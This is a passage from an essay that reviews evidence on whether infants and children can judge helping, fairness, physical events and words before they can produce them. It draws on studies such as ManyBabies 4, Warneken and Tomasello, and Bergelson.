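The result was 4.6 times as probable if infants had no preference as it was under a rival hypothesis in which every percentage of infants choosing the helper was equally likely. This is moderate evidence of no preference, but its strength depends on the rival hypothesis. Few psychologists would have predicted that only 10% of infants would choose the helper, yet this hypothesis treats 10% as being as likely as any other value. The factor is 3.7 against the hypothesis that 64% of infants choose the helper, and only 1.5, which is hardly evidence at all, against the hypothesis that 58% do.

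In Hamlin's laboratory, 23 of 32 infants had chosen the helper after watching the same animation, compared with 16 of 32 in Schlingloff's study. Two groups of 32 would differ this much roughly one time in ten even if the infants were no different, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Together, 39 of the 64 infants chose the helper, or 61%. Neither laboratory had tested enough infants to establish whether they prefer helpers.

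### Thirty-seven laboratories

ManyBabies, an international network of infant researchers, repeats well-known experiments in many laboratories at once, using a single procedure that its members agree on. The hill experiment was the network's fourth project, and Hamlin helped lead it. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal's reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data, and the journal committed to publishing the results regardless of the outcome.

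*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,018 infants by 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Some watched a helper push a climber up and a hinderer push it down. The others watched the same movements with an inanimate object in place of the climber.

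Of the infants who saw a climber, 49.34% chose the helper, and of those who saw an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. The difference, if any, was opposite to what a preference for helpers would predict, since more infants chose the upward pusher when it helped nobody.

These percentages work out at 149 of 302 infants and 148 of 265. The margin of error for the first group runs from about 44% to 55%. Calculated Schlingloff's way, the Bayes factor in favour of no preference for the helper is about 13.5 in the first group and about 2 in the group with the inanimate object. The first group's result is some 700,000 times as probable if infants have no preference as it is if 64% of them prefer the helper, and about 95 times as probable as it is if 58% do. At least in this version of the experiment, then, the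 first group did not come close to showing a preference for the helper.

| Hill experiment | Age of infants | Show | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 6 months | Live puppets | 12 of 12 |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 10 months | Live puppets | 14 of 16 |
| Woo and Hamlin | Not given here | Animation | 23 of 32 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 months | Animation | 16 of 32 |
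| Lucca and colleagues | 5.5–10.5 months | Animation | 149 of 302 |

The ManyBabies analysis left out 451 infants, or 44% of those tested. Losses on this scale are common in studies of babies. Schlingloff and colleagues excluded 19 of 51, of whom seven never reached for either character, five didn't watch enough of the show, four became too fussy, and three were lost to experimenter mistakes or faulty equipment. Infants who reach for neither character may have no preference, and if so, leaving them out makes the preference look more common than it is. That would have made ManyBabies more likely to find a preference. The exclusions could have hidden a real preference only if infants who liked the helper dropped out more often than those who liked the hinderer, and there is no obvious reason they would.

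The use of video matters more. It let every laboratory show exactly the same events, whereas live performances would have varied slightly between the 37 puppeteers. But Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had used live puppets, and infants may pay less attention to a screen. The task also requires them to recognise the object in front of them as the character from the video, which has nothing to do with whether they care about helping.

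The original report said that infants who had watched until they were bored chose the helper, or the character that pushed the inanimate object up, reliably more often than the other infants did (53.29% against 49.21%). This could have been taken as evidence that the experiment worked for infants who had seen enough. A correction by Lucca and colleagues (2025) withdrew the claim of a reliable difference, because the reported statistic described only the group that saw the inanimate object. Across both groups there was no reliable difference, and the Bayes factor of 1.73 in favour of no difference is too weak to settle the question. The study's conclusions stayed the same.

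### The average over many experiments

The ManyBabies result looks odd beside the rest of the literature. *Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) combined 26 published and unpublished papers in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of many experiments that gives more weight to more precise ones. On average, 68% of infants chose the character that behaved well. Margoni and Surian found signs that researchers had been less likely to publish disappointing results, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 64%.

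One sign of publication bias came from experiments with exactly 16 infants. In a group of that size, at least 12 must choose the helper for the result to pass the usual one-sided test of significance. If the true share of infants who choose the helper were 64%, only about one such experiment in four would reach that number, so a complete record should contain many failures. The record that Margoni and Surian found suggested that some failures had gone unpublished.

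Two newer meta-analyses disagree somewhat about the size of the preference. Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, added later papers to Margoni and Surian's data and found a preference of 58% in reaching and similar tasks. Tan calculated that an experiment would need 224 infants to detect a preference of that size reliably, far more than any experiment in the analysis had. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a second update, written in response to the ManyBabies result, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, from newborns to 32-month-olds, and included looking as well as reaching. The average was 64%, with a margin of error from 61% to 68%.

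Both updates found that live shows produced stronger preferences than films, though Margoni and Surian had not. Like Margoni and Surian, Tan found that infants preferred givers to takers more strongly than helpers to hinderers. None of the three found that the preference changed with age. Most abilities improve a great deal between three months and three years, so this is strange if the experiments measure a growing skill at judging. It would make more sense if the preference were there from the start or came from something other than judgement.

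### How both results can be right

An average of 64% across experiments is consistent with a result of 49% in one very large experiment if the experiments in the average differ. Suppose that half of all procedures lead 78% of infants to choose the helper and the other half lead to no preference. The average would be 64%, although no single procedure produced that figure. ManyBabies tested one procedure many times, so its result is precise for that procedure but gives little information about others. It also used film and showed helping rather than giving, and the meta-analyses associate both features with weaker preferences.

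In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), the psychologist Michael Frank points out that the project showed all its infants a single set of animations, which might have been flawed. Some people had suggested that they were too fast. In other large collaborations, changing the procedure has altered results far more than changing the participants. Frank doesn't find this explanation very comforting, because it means that a group of experts tried to design an experiment that would produce the preference and failed. Frank also takes seriously the possibility that the original finding was false.

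If it was, the average needs another explanation, and selective publication is the obvious one. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* found no evidence of publication bias, but it did find that larger experiments gave smaller preferences. Statisticians often treat that pattern as a warning of selective publication, because small experiments need a large effect to reach significance, and those that don't find one may go unpublished. The pattern can also have other causes. For example, researchers with large samples may use films more often.

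However, selective publication could explain these results on its own only if it were extreme. If infants had no preference, 12 or more would choose the helper in only about one in 26 experiments with 16 infants, so researchers would have had to discard around 25 failures for every such success. Smaller choices could produce the same results while discarding far fewer experiments. For example, researchers might test a few more infants when the result is nearly significant, or decide after the fact which infants had been too fussy to count. A puppeteer who knows which puppet is the helper might also move it more attractively without meaning to. Films remove that risk, so we would expect a smaller preference with films if live shows contain unintended hints, but we would also expect one if infants find films harder.

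The original result is also too far above the average to be likely by chance. If the true share were 64%, 26 or more of 28 infants would choose the helper in only about one in 2,000 experiments. Either the 2007 puppet show produced a much stronger preference than later ones did, or something besides the infants' preference contributed to the result.

Margoni and Surian found that Hamlin's laboratory and its collaborators reported stronger preferences for helpers than other researchers did. Tan found a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Hamlin's laboratory may have been more skilled at running experiments with infants, which takes practice, or its habits may have inflated its results. The first explanation is harder to defend given recent struggles to repeat classic findings in the laboratory, though not online, which Hamlin discussed in *Episode 32* of the podcast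 It's Innate.

Lucca and colleagues, Hamlin among them, concluded that the preference in the hill scene is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist. Later development seems the least likely of these, because Schlingloff's 15-month-olds had no preference either and none of the meta-analyses found an increase with age. The evidence as a whole best fits a weak preference that appears in some procedures and not in others. Infants would then still be poor evidence that judgement is robust. A preference that disappears when the puppets are shown on a screen doesn't extend well to unfamiliar material, unless the screen only stops infants from expressing a judgement they have already made.

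### Newborns

A few months after the ManyBabies result appeared, Hamlin also co-authored a paper that pointed in the opposite direction. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested 90 five-day-old infants. Newborns can't reach for a puppet, so the experimenters played two looping videos of grey balls side by side, for two one-minute showings, and measured how long each newborn looked at each video.

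In the first pair of films, one ball moved towards another or moved away from it. In the second pair, a ball tried twice to roll up a slope and fell back, and then another ball pushed it to the top or the bottom. For comparison, other newborns saw films in which the first ball never moved by itself, so there was no agent to approach, help or hinder.

| Films | Looked at approach, or upward push | Looked at avoidance, or downward push | Newborns who looked longer at approach, or upward push |
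|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Same movements, inert ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Same pushes, inert ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

Geraci and colleagues published their plan for the replication in advance. They had also meant to repeat the films with the inert ball, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

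Across the three experiments with social films, 42 of 54 newborns looked longer at the friendlier film, which would very rarely happen by chance. Hamlin told UBC Psychology, in *Kindness counts*, that the finding "could be telling us something really important about human nature". Five days is very little time to learn what helping is, so if newborns do respond to helping itself, the response is probably innate.

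But newborns might be responding to the ball's movement, which the push continues in the helping film and reverses in the hindering film. The comparison films can't rule this out, because the ball in them is inert and has no earlier movement to continue or reverse. Geraci and colleagues mention a related possibility for older infants, who may favour characters that match what others do without judging whether the act is good.

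The newborns who saw the films with the inert ball also had a preference. In the first minute, they looked at the downward push for 22.8 seconds and at the upward push for 12.9 seconds. Both this difference and the preference for helping among newborns who saw the social films disappeared in the second minute. In the repeat experiment, the preference for helping lasted through both minutes.

The newborns' results are also hard to reconcile with those of older infants. Hamlin's reply to Scarf and colleagues relied on the climber's gaze, which infants of six months and older apparently needed to understand what it wanted, but Geraci's balls had no faces. Newborns also showed a strong preference when watching films, while ManyBabies found none with films in infants who had had months to learn about people. Perhaps looking is a more sensitive measure than reaching. Tan calculated that an experiment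 on looking needs only about 23 infants, a tenth of the number for reaching, because the average effect was larger. When Tan compared the two directly, though, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The newborn experiment is promising evidence from one group of researchers until another laboratory has repeated it, including the films with the inert ball.

### Telling apart, preferring and evaluating

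Even a perfectly reliable result would not show what the infants were doing. They could be telling two acts apart, which only requires noticing a difference. They could prefer one character to another for any reason, as the infants in Scarf's experiment may have preferred whichever character appeared with the bouncing. Or they could be evaluating the characters, preferring one because of what it did for somebody else.

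When infants look longer at one event than another, that is good evidence they can tell the two apart, but what else it shows depends on the experiment. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom interpreted it as surprise when ten-month-olds looked longer at the climber approaching the hinderer. Geraci and colleagues interpreted it as preference when newborns looked longer at helping. Both readings are reasonable, but if the newborns had looked longer at hindering, someone could have said that it surprised them. The replication is therefore stronger evidence than the first experiment, since Geraci and colleagues had already committed to a prediction.

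In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies and found that infants look longer both at things that look new and at events that are conceptually new, such as those that violate what they know about objects or people. The two influences are independent, so a long look can reflect either. Schlingloff's 15-month-olds looked at the end of the helping film for 11.41 seconds on average and at the end of the hindering film for 11.39. That doesn't prove that they saw no difference, because an infant can notice a difference and find both films equally interesting.

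Reaching is better evidence of preference because the infant has to choose between the characters, but it doesn't show the reason for the choice. The experiments on intention and knowledge are the best evidence that infants evaluate the characters, because an infant drawn only to happy endings would have no reason to choose a helper that failed over a hinderer that failed. But these experiments are also among those that most need to be repeated by large groups of laboratories.

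A judge of character should also be able to evaluate people who are sometimes kind and sometimes not. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants looked more at a character that always helped than at one that always hindered. When the show included a character that behaved inconsistently, they looked almost equally at both characters, directing 52% of their looking to the one that was more helpful on average. This isn't clear evidence that infants cared only about the contrast between always helping and always hindering, because adding up a mixed record demands more memory and they may not have been able to keep count.

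People usually judge character to predict what someone will do next. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* says that somebody who has helped one person will probably be helpful in future. But an infant might prefer the helper and still expect it to help the same partner again but not anyone new.

An infant who thinks the helper is kind should expect it to be kind to strangers too. An infant who expects it to help only the same partner may instead have inferred that the two are friends or have some similar relationship. That inference is sensible, since helping often reveals a relationship, but an infant could make it without judging whether helping is good. It would also give the infant little reason to reach for the helper, since the infant isn't its friend, and this might partly explain why the preference for helpers is so fragile.

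The averages also don't show how many infants prefer helpers, because each infant in a reaching experiment usually makes only one choice. If 64% of infants choose the helper, every infant might lean slightly towards helpers, or 28% might firmly prefer them while the other 72% reach at random and half of those pick the helper by chance. On the second interpretation, Tan's figure of 58% would require only 16% of infants to have a firm preference.

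Whether infants can judge helpers before they can help therefore depends heavily on the standard used. By the usual standard for infant experiments, the preference appears at three months in the favourable studies, or at five days in Geraci's newborns. In the original puppet show, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, which meets something like Roger Brown's 90% standard for children's speech, but the averages fall far short of that standard at every age up to three years.

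## When children help, share and reach their own goals

Infants begin to help people with out-of-reach objects between 12 and 18 months, according to a review by Warneken (2015). So if the preference for helpers is real, it comes at least six months before helping. But an infant who can't yet crawl can't fetch a dropped pen even if it wants to, so the delay might have nothing to do with judgement. Studies of children helping, sharing and searching show that they are held back by more than limited movement.

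### Helping a clumsy stranger

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) used ten problems to test whether 24 infants aged 18 months would help a man they had just met. In one, he dropped a marker and strained to reach it. In another, he walked up to a closed cabinet with his arms full and bumped into the doors. In a third, his spoon fell through a hole in a box, and he groped for it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side. Every problem had a control version in which nothing had gone wrong, such as one where he threw the marker down on purpose. Each infant saw five of the problems and the control versions of the other five.

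In six of the ten situations, infants did the helpful thing reliably more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once, on average about five seconds after the problem began. Most did so while he was still looking at the object rather than at them. He never asked for help or rewarded it.

Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, tried those six situations with 24 younger infants. The 14-month-olds helped reliably in only three, all of which involved handing the man something he couldn't reach. Eighteen of them helped at least once, but they helped on only 28% of the occasions when he needed it. Helping has begun by 14 months by the usual standard for infant experiments, but it is far from meeting anything like the 90% standard Roger Brown used for children's speech.

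The infants had already opened the cabinet and the flap themselves to get a toy, so clumsiness doesn't explain their failures to help. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the infants either didn't see what the man wanted or didn't know what to do about it. Some infants stuck a hand through the hole and fumbled for the spoon just as he had, which looks more like knowing what he wanted but not how to get it. If so, they understood his goal before they could help him reach it. But if they didn't see what he wanted, it is harder to believe that much younger infants know what a puppet wants when it struggles with the lid of a box. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no separate measure of what the infants understood.

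Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), from the same research group, again found that infants help. Infants and chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person about equally often, and rewards made no difference. *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy* connects helping with judging more directly. It reports that infants preferred to help a person who had meant to give them a toy over one who hadn't, even if the toy never reached them. So infants old enough to help already seem to use some assessment of people when choosing whom to help. This is good evidence that the two abilities work together, but it doesn't show which came first.

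### Fair shares at 15 months

Blake, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014) recount in *The developmental origins of fairness* that psychologists used to think children didn't endorse equal shares until they were five or six. Looking experiments have since lowered that age considerably, and it is still falling. Research reviewed in *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* found an expectation of fairness at ten months but not at six or nine. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, simplified the scene to two biscuits and two puppets, and found that nine-month-olds expected each puppet to get one biscuit. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* lists a positive result at four months. The earliest known age evidently depends partly on how simple researchers can make the scene.

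Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, measured both expectations of fairness and sharing in the same infants. Each infant first watched films in which an adult handed out crackers or milk to two people while a screen hid the amounts. The infant then saw still pictures of an equal and an unequal division. On average, infants looked at the unequal one for 10.6 seconds and the equal one for 8.1. When the people were missing from the pictures, the difference disappeared, so infants weren't just drawn to lopsided displays.

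Next, the infant chose one of two toys and received the other as well. A stranger then asked for a toy. Of the 38 infants with usable results, 12 gave up the toy they had chosen, 14 gave the other one and 12 gave nothing.

| What the infant gave | Looked longer at the unequal division | Looked longer at the equal division |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred toy | 11 | 1 |
| The other toy | 2 | 12 |
| Nothing | 8 | 4 |

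If infants come to expect fairness before they are willing to give up a favourite toy, many should look longer at the unequal division but keep the toy, and few should do the opposite. Among the infants who gave something, two fit the first pattern and one fit the second, which is no evidence for either order. If the infants who gave nothing are included, the numbers are ten and one. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 85 experiments, so it would favour the view that judging develops first.

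But those 12 infants may simply have been shy. They showed more anxiety about the stranger, and 70% avoided looking at the stranger at least once, compared with 12% of the others. Their eight-to-four split in looking could also easily be due to chance. Schmidt and Sommerville leave these infants out of the main comparison and conclude that fairness and altruism develop in "a parallel and interwoven fashion".

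The 14 infants who gave the other toy are puzzling. Infants who didn't care about fairness should have looked equally at both pictures, yet 12 of these 14 looked longer at the equal division. Schmidt and Sommerville suggest that they were watching the movements rather than the people's shares. The hand had spent 15% longer on one side than the other, so an infant who noticed only that might have been surprised to see equal amounts. This could be right, but it means attributing longer looks at the unequal division to moral concern and longer looks at the equal division to expectations about physical events.

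### Keeping the stickers

Older children can say what is fair. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children aged three to eight at a museum four scented stickers each. The children could put any number in an envelope for another child. Afterwards, they said how many stickers a different child should have left for *them*. A second group said how many they ought to share, without having to share any. A third group, in a follow-up study, predicted how many they would share.

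| Age | Gave | Predicted they would give | Said they should give | Said another child should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.76 | 2.40 |
| 5–6 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.35 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

Children of every age thought it was right to give about half, but only the oldest did so. Blake and colleagues call this the *knowledge–behaviour gap*.

The paper's title overstates the case slightly, because no child in the experiment said "I should" and then didn't. The children who gave stickers away were judging what someone else should give them, and a child who merely liked stickers would also keep most of their own and recommend generosity to others. The children who said what they themselves should give had no selfish reason to recommend generosity, so their answers are better evidence that three-year-olds know the norm, although they didn't have to give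 any stickers away.

Trouble with arithmetic may help explain why the younger children don't share equally when numbers are larger or harder to divide, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Solving the knowledge-behavior gap* reports that in experiments with children aged two and a half to five and a half, skill with numbers explained why older children shared more fairly. But Smith and colleagues used only four stickers so that the youngest could split them without advanced counting. They also cite a study in several cultures. In most of them, children as young as three divided things equally between two dolls but kept more when they were one of the recipients.

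Two findings count against another possible explanation, weak self-control. First, the children in the sharing group played two games that required self-control. In one, they had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Children who did better at this shared more, but only because older children both did better at the game and shared more. Second, a child who means to be fair but gives in to temptation at the last moment should predict an equal split, whereas the three- and four-year-olds predicted that they would give about one sticker.

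The remaining factor is motivation. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment in which one child could accept or reject a division of sweets with another, and rejecting it meant that both got nothing. Children aged four to seven rejected a division that gave them one sweet and the other child four, but accepted the reverse. Greed alone would have led them to accept both offers, so they seem to have cared about having more than the other child. From about eight, children rejected both. Yet when two three-year-olds have worked together to get a reward, they often divide it equally without being told to.

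Three-year-olds can therefore share equally and sometimes do. Between three and eight, the main change is in how much weight they give the norm when following it means giving something up. Millidge's claim was about *ability*, so the four or five years between stating the norm and following it can't show that the ability to judge develops before the ability to produce. Children's judgments of how much to share stayed near half at every age, which is easier when they don't have to give anything up, while their actual sharing varied with age and with how they had got the goods.

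### Smart infants and baffled toddlers

Children usually want to find a hidden ball, so when they fail, a lack of motivation is less likely to be the reason. In *Representation of Objects and Events* (2003), the psychologist Rachel Keen asked why infants "look so smart and toddlers look so dumb". She wrote that very young infants can tell physically impossible events from possible ones, but two-year-olds fail at searches that seem to need the same knowledge.

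In the experiment that many of the searches imitate, four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen. When the screen went up, the ball was either resting on a shelf or lying on the floor underneath, as if it had passed through the shelf. The infants looked longer when the ball was underneath. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000, *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*) turned this into a search task. They dropped a ball behind a screen three times, and each time showed the child that it had landed on the floor. Then they put in a shelf, placed one cup on it and one below it, dropped the ball again and let the child look for it.

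Only 12 of 30 two-year-olds chose the cup on the new shelf. Children who had not seen a ball fall and had to guess chose that cup 25 times out of 30, probably because it was easier to reach. The two-year-olds had apparently gone back to where they had last seen the ball. When the shelf had been there from the start, 80% chose correctly. At two and a half, 14 of 15 children succeeded even with the new shelf.

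In another experiment, Hood and colleagues dropped a toy without showing the children any earlier landings, and two-year-olds still did no better than guessing. Repeating an old location therefore doesn't fully explain their errors, though Hood and colleagues acknowledge that mixing different kinds of trials may have made this version harder.

*Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) reviews a long series of experiments in which a ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with four doors and stops against a wall whose top shows above the screen. The child only has to open the door next to the wall. Two-year-olds can open the doors and play eagerly, but they don't choose the right door reliably until about three.

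Researchers have tried several ways to help the children. They wrapped the wall in flashing lights, made the ball hit it with a clunk and replaced the wall with a human hand, but success rose by only a few percentage points. When two-year-olds watched the ball come to rest before researchers lowered the screen, only two of 18 did better than chance. But nearly all the two-year-olds found a toy car when a pompom on its short aerial showed through a window in the door, so they could search correctly when they could see part of the object.

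The simplest explanation for the difference between looking and searching is that researchers have read too much into looking times, and infants don't understand solid objects as well as the experiments suggest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Infant Cognition* reports the doubts of Nora Newcombe, who says that most children can't accurately predict how an object will look after turning until they are about four and a half. She thinks that much of cognitive development needs rethinking for this reason. Hood and colleagues reply that many infant experiments have controlled for unusual-looking displays and still found the effect.

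A second explanation is that toddlers have the knowledge, but only weakly. A faint memory of where the ball should be might be enough to make a child look a little longer, but not enough to guide a search. This resembles Hu and Frank's account of language models that pass a forced-choice test but write the wrong answer when they have to produce one. On this view, looking and searching draw on the same ability, but searching requires it to be stronger, so earlier success at looking doesn't show that a separate ability to judge develops first.

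The third explanation is closer to Millidge's contrast. In a looking experiment, the child sees where the ball ended up and need only notice that something is wrong. In a search, the child must work out the location in advance, so the two tasks differ roughly as verification differs from generation. Hood and colleagues mention an experiment in which two-year-olds watched objects roll off a cliff. The children said that a straight drop "looked silly" compared with a proper curve, but when asked beforehand where the object would land, they pointed straight down. The children gave their judgments in words, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting looking times.

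But two-year-olds can sometimes predict. In one of the ramp experiments, a puppet opened a door and found no ball. Two-year-olds looked longer when the ball should have been behind that door, as if they had expected to see it there. The screen then rose to show the ball either in its proper place or beyond the wall, and they looked for about the same time in both cases. Keen and Shutts suggest that the empty doorway had already surprised them. That is plausible, though this second part of the experiment was the one that most resembled the infant studies.

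In another experiment, 17 two-year-olds placed a small doll on the ramp so that she could "catch" the ball. After the experimenters tilted the ramp the other way, the children put her in the right place 49% of the time, a good result on a ramp 75 centimetres long. With the screen in front, they were right 32% of the time, not reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing among four doors. Keen and Shutts conclude that the children's difficulty is imagining an arrangement they can't see. If they are right, neither acting nor predicting is in itself too hard for two-year-olds.

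One study tested both looking and searching in the same children. On the ramp with four doors, two-and-a-half-year-olds looked longer when the ball was on the wrong side of the wall, but then searched behind the wrong doors. Of the studies here, this comes closest to showing that children can judge an outcome before they can produce it. However, the ball always rolled from the same direction, so the wrong side was also the unfamiliar side, and children look longer at unfamiliar things. The puppet study avoided this problem, but it didn't test whether two-year-olds could search correctly.

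### Velcro mittens

Infants may also learn to judge some actions by performing them. Most begin reaching for things on purpose between four and six months of age. To test the effect of starting sooner, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens and toys that stuck to them, so that infants who couldn't grasp could pick up a teddy bear by swiping at it.

The training lasted only 200 seconds. The infants also watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The toys then swapped places, and the person reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. An infant who thinks of reaching as movement towards a place should find the reach to the new place more novel, while one who thinks of it as an attempt to get a particular toy should find the reach for the other toy more novel.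 Infants who had worn the mittens beforehand looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, while those who wore them only afterwards showed no difference in looking time.

The two groups differed only in when they had the training, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of ages. It suggests that producing an action, even with much help from Velcro, can improve an infant's understanding of the same action by someone else. Sommerville and colleagues also cite work in which ten-month-olds who were better at pulling a cloth to get a toy were better at recognising that goal when someone else pulled one.

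Infants who use the mittens also see the toys move more, and that alone might have explained the effect. To test this, Gerson and Woodward's *Learning from their own actions* compared infants who used the mittens with infants who only watched. Using the mittens had an effect that watching didn't, but it didn't carry over when the person reached for toys that hadn't been part of the training. The understanding the infants gained was therefore very limited and fragile.

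Van den Berg and Gredebäck's *The sticky mittens paradigm* (2020) reviewed 17 later studies of the mittens. It found good support for the effect on how infants see other people's actions, with positive results in six independent studies, but much weaker evidence that mittens improve infants' own reaching. Some of the apparently successful studies shared the same infants, and in one, the trained group had reached more than the others even before training. Amy Needham, who had helped to develop the method, disputed some of these criticisms in a reply, *Learning from sticky mittens* (2021).

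Newer evidence has mostly supported the doubts about reaching. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) published their plan in advance and tested 96 Swedish three-month-olds. Two weeks of daily practice with sticky mittens didn't improve the infants' reaching. An earlier experiment, *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, found that only infants who wore non-sticky mittens came to touch toys more than untrained infants did.

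This makes the original finding harder to explain, although it doesn't refute it. If the mittens don't make infants better at reaching, improved skill can't be what changes their view of other people's reaches. Perhaps a few minutes of getting what they wanted is enough to make them notice goals. The Swedish study tested the infants' reaching, so it doesn't show whether the effect on understanding would replicate in an equally careful test.

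Practice does not seem to be necessary either. Some researchers had used the mittens to teach infants to notice when a person reaches for something by a needlessly indirect route. Van den Berg and Gredebäck describe five later experiments in which Liu and colleagues found that infants could notice this without any training, although the effect was larger in the earlier experiments with mittens. So practice at reaching can help infants judge how others reach, but they have at least some understanding of reaching before they can do it themselves.

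### How much the ages can tell us

| | Earliest sign of judging | Earliest sign of producing | What else might explain the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Preferring helpers, before 6 months in the favourable studies | Handing over objects, 14 months | Infants must be able to move about and fetch things |
| Equal shares | Expecting them, 4–15 months | Dividing a jointly earned reward, 3 years | Sharing costs the child something |
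| Solid barriers | Looking longer at impossible events, by 4 months | Finding the ball, 2½–3 years | The child must imagine what is behind the screen |
| Reaching | Recognising a reach for a toy, 3 months with mittens | Reaching on purpose, 4–6 months | Mittens provide some of the action early |

In all four rows, the first sign of judging appears at a younger age than the first sign of producing. But nearly all the ages for judging come from looking or preference tests, which have a more lenient standard and which researchers have spent decades simplifying. If they had put as much work into the tests of producing, the gaps would probably be smaller, as the pompom example suggests.

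None of these studies followed the same infants from month to month until they had acquired both abilities, which is the obvious way to find out which came first. Schmidt and Sommerville tested both abilities in the same children, but only once. This can show how the abilities are related but gives only weak evidence about which develops first.

The best evidence that judging comes first is from the hidden-ball studies. Children recognised a wrong outcome at an age when they couldn't find the right one, though they wanted to and were physically able to. One study found this in the same children. But these studies test judgements about where a ball can go. For judgements of value, the ages suggest at most that infants may respond to helping and fairness some months before they can help or share, and the length of that gap depends heavily on the tests.

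## Understanding and speaking in children's language

Language allows a fairer comparison than helping or searching, because a child can both hear and say the same sentence. Researchers have often tested understanding and speaking on the same words, and sometimes in the same children. Children understand single words several months before they say them. With some parts of grammar, though, they seem to speak correctly for a year or more before they understand others correctly.

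### First words

Infants usually say their first words just before their first birthday. *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning* (Bergelson, 2020) reviews experiments showing that infants understand some words months earlier. In the most common kind, an infant sees two pictures, such as a blueberry and a banana, and hears "Where's the banana?" while a camera records where the infant looks. Some pictures attract infants more than others, so each picture has to be the right answer on some trials and the wrong one on others.

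Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported in 2012 that infants of six to nine months already pass such tests. The infants know common words for foods, body parts and the people who look after them. They learn "eat" and "uh-oh" a few months later, although parents say these words often. Bergelson thinks the delay occurs because the things these words refer to are brief and look different each time.

A single experiment covers only 2 to 16 words. To estimate a child's whole vocabulary, researchers ask parents to mark the words their child understands and the words their child says on a checklist, usually one of the MacArthur–Bates inventories. The Wordbank database collects completed checklists from many studies. Parents of a typical American one-year-old mark several dozen words as understood and fewer than ten as spoken. By 16 months, the typical figures are well over a hundred understood and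 a few dozen spoken.

Parents can observe speaking much more easily than understanding. When a child says "ball", others can hear it, though they may disagree about whether "ba" counts. Understanding often leaves no visible sign, since an infant who understands "banana" may just go on eating. An infant who waves at "bye-bye" may be responding to the coats and the open door rather than the word. Parents therefore have to guess, and Bergelson notes that they differ in how they guess.

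The checklists and the experiments also show different patterns in how understanding grows. On the checklists, the number of words children understand rises steadily between 8 and 18 months. In the experiments, infants improve sharply at around 12 to 14 months. Bergelson trusts the experiments more because they measure understanding directly. But both could be right, since a checklist counts how many words a child understands, while an experiment measures how reliably infants respond to a few common ones.

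The sharp improvement doesn't seem to come from hearing more words. Monthly recordings in the homes of 44 infants showed that the number of nouns they heard hardly changed between 6 and 17 months. Perhaps infants need a certain number of good examples of each word and reach that number soon after their first birthday. Bergelson prefers the idea that they become better at learning from what they hear, as their attention, memory and knowledge of speech improve. Bergelson also suggests that starting to speak may help infants realise what words are for. If so, producing words would improve understanding. The timing fits, but Bergelson offers this only as something to test.

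The long delay between understanding a word and saying it also occurs only in early childhood. Bergelson points out that kindergarteners who have just seen a new creature called a blicket can immediately say "I like blickets!" Much of the delay in infancy may therefore come from the difficulty of making the sounds.

Toddlers' mistakes suggest another reason why speech can lag behind understanding. Many toddlers call every four-legged animal "doggie", but when someone asks them to point to the doggie, many pick a dog over a cow. If they thought the word meant any four-legged animal, they should be equally likely to pick either. They may know that a cow isn't a dog but be unable to recall "cow", and so use the nearest word they have.

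Some children probably do know that "doggie" means only dogs, but the pointing test can't prove it. A child who thinks the word applies to all animals but fits dogs best would also pick the dog. As in Hu and Frank's forced-choice tests of language models, choosing the best of several options takes less knowledge than producing the right answer.

### Who is pushing whom

A simple argument for why understanding must always come first is that speakers have to know what a word or an ending means before they can use it to express that meaning. *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology* (Ünal and Papafragou, 2016) repeats this argument and then lists several cases that seem to contradict it. One of the oldest concerns word order.

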